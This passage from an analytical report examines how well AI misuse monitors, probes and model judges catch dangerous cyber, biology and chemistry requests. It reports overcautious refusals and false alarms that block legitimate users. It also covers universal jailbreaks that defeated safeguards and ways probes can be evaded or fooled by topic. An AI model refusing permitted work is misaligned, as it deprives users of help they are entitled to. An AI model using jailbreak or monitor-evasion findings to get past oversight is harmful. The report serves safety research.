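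The evidence would also need to include steady recall. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cyber examples, but a perfect score can't rule out a small loss on harder cases. Better classification therefore probably accounts for some of the 60%, but we don't know how much. Blocking a request to find a complex flaw could also be correct under Fable 5's rules but a false positive under Fable 5.1's.

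Anthropic's capability tests support where it drew the boundary. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so the newer model was no better at finding them. But it was much better at exploiting them. It got the top exploit score on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5, and in a test on the Firefox browser it produced working exploits in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4%. Since Opus 5 was already available and allowed to search source code, letting Fable 5.1 do so probably adds little uplift. A classifier couldn't determine this from a single request, but a developer can measure it before release by running what the model writes.

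False alarms remain a problem. In September 2026, Anthropic left cybersecurity off its list of the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. It charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output, but not for cyber requests blocked at the same stage.

### Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes that screen requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and reports error rates on several kinds of request. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attack requests and the short harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. The table compares the team's selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

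| Requests | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that become malicious over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
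| Attack requests reworded by a language model | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither is better in every case. The rates for harmless conversations are all consistent with a set of 61 conversations, so the difference in that row would be 7 false alarms against 12. The best results came from a cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests the probe was unsure about, which were about 8% of the total, though the error bars are wide.

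The team chose the probe's cutoff by weighting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses. This mostly reflects how rare attacks are, though it looks like the opposite of OpenAI's preference for recall.

The labels are more expert than those of most guard tests, but they describe requests, and the probes never see an answer.

### A probe that also reads answers

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters, built for Reflection AI's model Beam, that scores every token of requests and answers. On 6,282 test sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a far larger model that read the text, caught 72.7% of the harmful passages when its cutoffs were set by the same method.

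A language model produced all the labels by answering a fixed series of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy. If its uncertain answers led to conflicting verdicts, the passage got no label and didn't count in the test, which removed many of the hardest cases. The probe had also trained on more than a million labels from this process, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On a separate set of isolated requests, most of the probe's advantage disappeared. The probe caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 75.5% and 2.9% for Kimi K3.

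The probe was also better at catching harmful requests than harmful assistance. As Alfano and colleagues point out, detecting a user's intent doesn't show that a monitor can recognize harmful assistance.

In some sessions, the agent's commands ran in real, isolated computer environments. The conversation included the results, which often showed the labelling model whether an earlier step had worked. But the labelling questions were about policy, and a failed attack could still be labelled harmful.

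### OpenAI's monitors, and attacks scored by results

The monitors for GPT-5.6 use the same two-tier design for cybersecurity as for biology. On similar expert-validated tests, OpenAI reports lower recall for cybersecurity.

| What the system checked | Cybersecurity recall | Biology recall |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 74.9% | 87.7% |
| Answers | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| Overall | 80.6% | 94.8% |

As with biology, OpenAI gives no precision or false-alarm rate. If the overall figure covers the same conversations and counts a flag on either the request or the answer, the request check caught about half of the biology cases that the answer check missed, but only 0.8 of the 20.2 percentage points it missed in cybersecurity.

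OpenAI also measured how much an attacker could accomplish despite the safeguards. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI tested on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI made further changes it solved none.

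This comes much closer to measuring uplift than policy labels do, because an answer that doesn't help solve the task adds nothing to the attacker's score. But the final 0% covers only the one attack that OpenAI had fixed. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

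OpenAI reports that under standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (code that shows a flaw is real). For verified defenders with an access level called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. A working exploit can be forbidden for one user and approved for another, so even with a perfect test of whether the code works, a monitor couldn't decide from the result alone whether to block it.

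Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI and OpenAI all describe their cyber monitors in some detail, but none mentions running an answer's code before deciding whether to block it. Time is one practical reason, since a live guard may have a tenth of a second, while ExploitGym gives a model two or six hours for each task. The developer would also need a copy of the software or network the user has in mind, and a failed run might only mean that the copy was wrong.

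### Chemistry

Chemistry answers are hard to check for the same reason as laboratory biology answers. Software can confirm that an equation balances or that a molecule's structure is possible, but neither check shows that a reaction will work under the stated conditions. In one of the few direct tests of whether a grader notices such errors, rubric grading caught only about a tenth of the chemistry mistakes inserted for the test. That test didn't include moderation models.

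Most other figures combine chemistry with something else. In 2025, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had cut false positives by a factor of ten since it first described its classifiers for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If chemistry had caused 5% of the original false positives, the total could have fallen that far with no improvement in chemistry. OpenAI gives no separate chemistry figures for its monitor or for its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, which cover biology, violence and cybersecurity.

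The outside tests have the same gap. The expert-written BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal cover only biology, as do the guard tests by LatchBio and by Quan and colleagues. The BELLS benchmark included chemical weapons but grouped them with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its result for that group shows only whether a guard recognized an openly dangerous request.

Results from biology may not apply to chemistry. Many hazardous chemicals are also ordinary industrial materials, and factory workers, farmers and students have everyday reasons to ask about them. A moderation model's false-alarm rate on virology questions is therefore a poor guide to how often it would block these legitimate questions.

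## When the monitor knows less than the model it watches

A monitor that can't test whether an answer works has to judge it from its existing knowledge. For biology questions on Fable 5, a small classifier has to judge answers from a model that outperforms experts on some tasks. One argument is that such a classifier can't measure uplift, and the usual reply is that it doesn't need to.

### The argument from missing knowledge

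An answer gives uplift only if enough of it is correct. To recognize a correct answer in an expert field, a monitor needs enough knowledge to produce it, a way to test it, or a trusted reference. A small monitor reading live traffic has none of these, so it can't judge uplift.

The premise about correctness is roughly true, at least for a novice in a laboratory. The premise about recognizing a right answer is more doubtful, because people often check things they couldn't have produced. Someone who would have to search for the factors of 8,051 can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Multiplication is a quick and reliable test, but no calculation of that kind exists for a laboratory procedure. Checking a procedure can even be harder than writing one, because the writer needs to know only one method that works, while the checker has to assess whichever method the writer chose. In the same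 way, a baker who has mastered a single sponge recipe may not know whether a stranger's recipe with different ingredients would rise.

Finding a fault is also easier than showing that there are none. One impossible temperature is enough to reject a recipe, but a monitor that finds nothing wrong may have missed the error. The PhD scientists in OpenAI's troubleshooting test often failed to identify a serious mistake even though they knew the procedure had gone wrong.

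Simple arithmetic shows what happens when a monitor has to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose it answers each question itself and accepts the guarded model's answer only if the two agree. The monitor is right with probability $a$, the guarded model is right with probability $g$, their errors are independent, and they never make the same mistake. The monitor's verdict is then correct with probability

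$$A = a + (1-a)(1-g)$$

Suppose a monitor judges a model's answers by comparing them with its own. If each is right half the time, independently of the other, and their wrong answers never match, 75% of the monitor's verdicts are correct. If the model improves to 90% and the monitor stays the same, only 55% of the monitor's verdicts are correct, because it still rejects half of the model's correct answers and there are now more of them. Real errors overlap, so these figures are only illustrative.

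The argument is missing a fourth source of evidence, the guarded model's track record. In the same example, a monitor that assumed every answer was right would be correct 90% of the time without any knowledge of the field. The track record doesn't show which answers are wrong, but this matters less often as the guarded model improves.

The last premise, that a live monitor has no access to knowledge, test or reference, depends on how the monitor is designed. A developer could give it a library of verified answers, but for dangerous biology that library would itself be hazardous, and it would be least complete where the guarded model does something new.

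### Grading with and without a reference

Experiments on language models as judges support the main part of the argument. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can agree well with human graders on average and still struggle on questions it couldn't answer itself. Giving the judge correct reference answers written by people helped. With better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders more closely than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-generated references.

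With a good reference, people can also grade answers without being experts. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the paper's authors graded GPT-4o's answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They didn't need specialist legal training, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.88 (1 is perfect). A model judge matched the human verdict on 88.3% of answers. It accepted about 3% of the answers the humans marked wrong and rejected 15% of those they marked right, often because an answer was accurate but underspecified.

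Language models did worse at grading legal work that calls for interpretation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and another language model's grades diverged substantially from the human examiners'.

Even with a reference, a judge may fall back on what it already believes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade by the reference. The researchers then swapped the true reference for a false one. A judge that followed its instructions would accept a candidate that matched the false reference and reject one that matched the truth. These are some of the results on science questions, where the false reference was a random answer of the same type and guessing would score 50%:

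| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

Larger models weren't consistently better at this. Asking a judge to reason step by step didn't solve the problem either. The versions built for reasoning did far better, but that reasoning usually takes too long for a live guard.

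The false references were sometimes absurd, so a judge might have been right not to follow them. A monitor is more likely to face a true reference that contradicts its own false belief. Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used the judge's wrong answer as the swapped reference. The judges graded about equally well with that reference and with the true one. A true reference therefore seems able to correct a judge's mistaken belief, as Krumdick and colleagues' results also suggest.

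*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a limit on how far model judges can replace expert labels. Statistical methods can use a small set of expert labels to correct the bias in a large set of model verdicts. But if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels to measure a new model's accuracy without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

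### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can check a stronger AI system. Kenton and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In one setup, called consultancy, a weak judge questioned a stronger model that argued for one of two answers. In the other, called debate, two stronger models argued for opposite answers.

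Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy was an easy baseline to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate was not significantly better than letting the judge answer alone without the source article. On tasks where the answer was in an article, debate did worse than giving the judge the article. These results are from 2024 and the models are long out of date, but the benefit of giving the judge the article is consistent with the later studies of references, in which access to a reliable source helped a great deal.

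A moderation model is in a weaker position than the judge in a consultancy, because it reads one answer and can't ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people judged a consultant, many of their errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A monitored model that is honestly trying to help has no assigned side to defend, so its mistakes should be less well hidden, though they may still be hard to find in a long technical answer.

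*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites 2025 work that estimates how the probability of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the model. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for biology guard models, although it would show how quickly a fixed classifier falls behind as models improve.

### Expert judgement without an answer key

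In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on judging proposals for AI safety research, a task with no reference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

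The best model, Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. Every other model tested, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models, but none came close to the human estimate. Baig and colleagues made that estimate by comparing the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

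Some of the failure came from models focusing on how well each proposal answered the question it responded to, although the instructions told judges not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, the model got only about 23% on the other 18 pairs, which is far too low to be explained by random guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. As in Mahato's tests of graders, the models could do more than the original task setup showed.

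A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objects that the humans had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The objection has some merit, since Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest effort. More time might also have changed the researchers' labels.

The benchmark is only partly relevant to technical answers. In 21% of their disagreements, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and such differences in values don't affect whether a reaction works. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 9% arose because one researcher didn't know of earlier work. Both problems would also arise in judging a laboratory procedure. The models tested were also much larger than any guard model. The 60% figure is therefore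 not an estimate of how well a monitor would judge biology, but it does show that a model with expert-level knowledge can be a poor judge of expert work.

The human results may be more useful to anyone labelling uplift. Before discussion, and counting judgments at every confidence level, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident judgments, agreement rose to 68%. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. If biosecurity experts behave similarly, a single expert's quick label is a weak standard for training or testing a classifier.

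### Blocking without judging

The counterargument is that a monitor does not have to determine whether an answer is true. A librarian can shelve a book on quantum mechanics without understanding the equations. Similarly, a small classifier can detect that an answer gives detailed instructions for work on a dangerous virus, and block it whether or not the instructions would succeed.

This is a very good reply. If the forbidden category contains every dangerous answer and the monitor catches everything in the category, then its inability to tell which answers work causes no misses, only false alarms on answers that were harmless because they were wrong. Those false alarms also do little harm, since a biologist who never receives a faulty protocol has usually lost nothing and may have been saved weeks of work.

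A more capable guarded model doesn't necessarily make the category of its responses harder to recognize, because a correct procedure has to name its materials and steps just as a wrong one does. Even the very small BioSafe-Guard caught nearly all toxin-design requests. The monitor's ignorance is a serious problem for measuring uplift, but it matters much less if a developer only wants to prevent it.

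But the reply holds only if the monitor can recognize the category without expert knowledge. That is not always possible, since recognizing the hazards in BioSecBench-Refusal's red-team tasks took expert analysis of the attached data. Developers also define some categories in terms of uplift, as OpenAI does for biology and Anthropic does for finding software flaws. The monitor can't apply those categories without knowing what the help would add.

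The other assumption is that the category contains every dangerous answer. People write policies for hazards they already know about, but a model that does original science may find one nobody has listed. Similarly, Anthropic's classifier let most of the toxin and venom work through because its policy didn't cover experts studying new compounds. A developer can widen the category until it includes most of the field, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

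### The price of a wide category

A wide filter category deprives users of more correct answers as the guarded model improves. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 honest questions. Users lose 4,000 correct answers if the model would have answered 40% of them correctly, and 9,000 if a newer model would have answered 90% correctly. Passing the questions to the older model would recover 4,000 of those 9,000, but the remaining loss of 5,000 grows as the newer model improves.

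This doesn't mean that developers should block less, because correct answers help malicious users as well. Let $C_F$ be the cost of withholding a correct answer from an honest user, and $C_M$ the harm from giving one to a malicious user. If the model is right with probability $g$ and wrong answers do nothing for anyone, the threshold for blocking is

$$q > \frac{g\,C_F}{g\,C_F + g\,C_M} = \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

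so $g$ cancels. The best policy stays the same while both kinds of mistake become more expensive. Harm might even grow faster than benefit, since a long project can fail because of one bad step and a more accurate model makes it much more likely that every step is right. That would also apply to a long project in vaccine research.

A monitor that could judge correctness would do little to help honest users whose answers are blocked, because the answers it could safely release would be the wrong ones. These users would gain more from a monitor that could tell their requests from malicious ones, or from a check on who is asking.

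*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows how much refusals can lower a model's score. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted its refusals as failures, its score was 55.56%, and it fell from second place to 94th. Hardly any of the blocked answers could have been dangerous, because these are exam questions. The lower score overstates the loss for people using Anthropic's chat service, who would have received an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

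The article also reports results for that fallback on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the system passed 17.6% of those it diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference. The overall pass rate was 22.0% because most tasks never triggered the filter.

### Borrowing the guarded model's knowledge

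An activation probe can get around the knowledge gap because it uses the guarded model's activations, which may reflect information that model has inferred from the text. If the guarded model improves, its activations may become more informative even if the probe stays the same size.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tried to fix a known weakness of probes, which is that a few alarming words can decide the verdict. Their probe gives each token a score, $z_t$, and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. An earlier design, from Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers++, gives most weight in training to the highest-scoring windows. He and colleagues instead average the eight highest:

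$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k} \qquad\qquad z_{\text{exchange}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{top 8}} \bar z_t$$

During training, they also penalize harmless conversations whose suspicious passages have very uneven scores. Both changes push the probe to rely on sustained evidence. But the windows overlap, so a single word can fall in all eight, and averaging alone doesn't guarantee eight separate pieces of evidence.

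The new design raised recall by 35.55% (apparently percentage points) at a cutoff where the probe flagged 1% of harmless exchanges. On the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the probe had about 262,000 parameters. It did as well on biology as the whole model fine-tuned as a classifier, better on chemistry, and worse on a general set of high-stakes conversations.

Two further results suggest that the probe draws on the guarded model's understanding. He and colleagues encoded some of the test text so that the model couldn't read it, and the probe did little better than chance. After they taught the model to read the encoding, the same probe, without retraining, separated harmful from harmless text almost perfectly. The probe's chemistry score also rose from 76.2% to 80.5% as the guarded model grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

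Those chemistry scores are roughly the average recall at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, with extra weight on the low rates. Random guessing would score about 2%. The same measure shows how much the probe's success depends on the harmless examples in the test:

| Harmless examples in the test | Score on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chats, against harmful biology | 96.0% |
| Permitted biology conversations, against forbidden ones | 68.3% |
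| Ordinary chats, against harmful chemistry | 87.6% |
| Harmless chemistry chats, against harmful chemistry | 68.0% |
| School and college science questions, against harmful chemistry | 99.9% |

The probe did much worse when the harmless conversations were about the same subject as the harmful ones, so some of its success elsewhere came from recognizing the topic. Topic can't be the whole explanation, because the probe separated science exam questions from harmful chemistry almost perfectly. But exam questions look very different from chat messages, which would make the two easier to tell apart.

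He and colleagues tested false alarms with 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, that each contained an alarming biological term. Every probe and the fine-tuned classifier did worse on these prompts than on the main biology test. Most probes also flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. The new design still has trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms, like those working biologists have.

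### Whether a probe detects correctness or topic

None of these tests shows whether a probe can recognize a correct answer. The training labels mark exchanges as harmful or harmless under a policy. For chemistry, a language model generated requests for prohibited information and harmless questions on related topics. A probe can match such labels without using information about whether the instructions work, even if the guarded model's activations contain that information.

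A model's activations seem to show whether it believes its own answer, since earlier work on strategic dishonesty found that probes could detect answers a model had deliberately made wrong. An honest mistake may leave no such sign, as may have been the case when the models in Hong and colleagues' trial recommended the wrong pieces of DNA. A probe can't read knowledge that the guarded model lacks, so at best it could detect that the model believes its answer.

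A probe that can tell working answers from mistaken ones would still be valuable when the guarded model knows more than any affordable monitor. To find out whether such a probe is possible, researchers could train one on pairs of answers that cover the same topic in the same amount of detail, where one is confirmed to work and the other contains an honest error. The probe would then have to succeed on subjects that weren't in its training data. The test could use harmless laboratory procedures, but experts would have to confirm which answers work.
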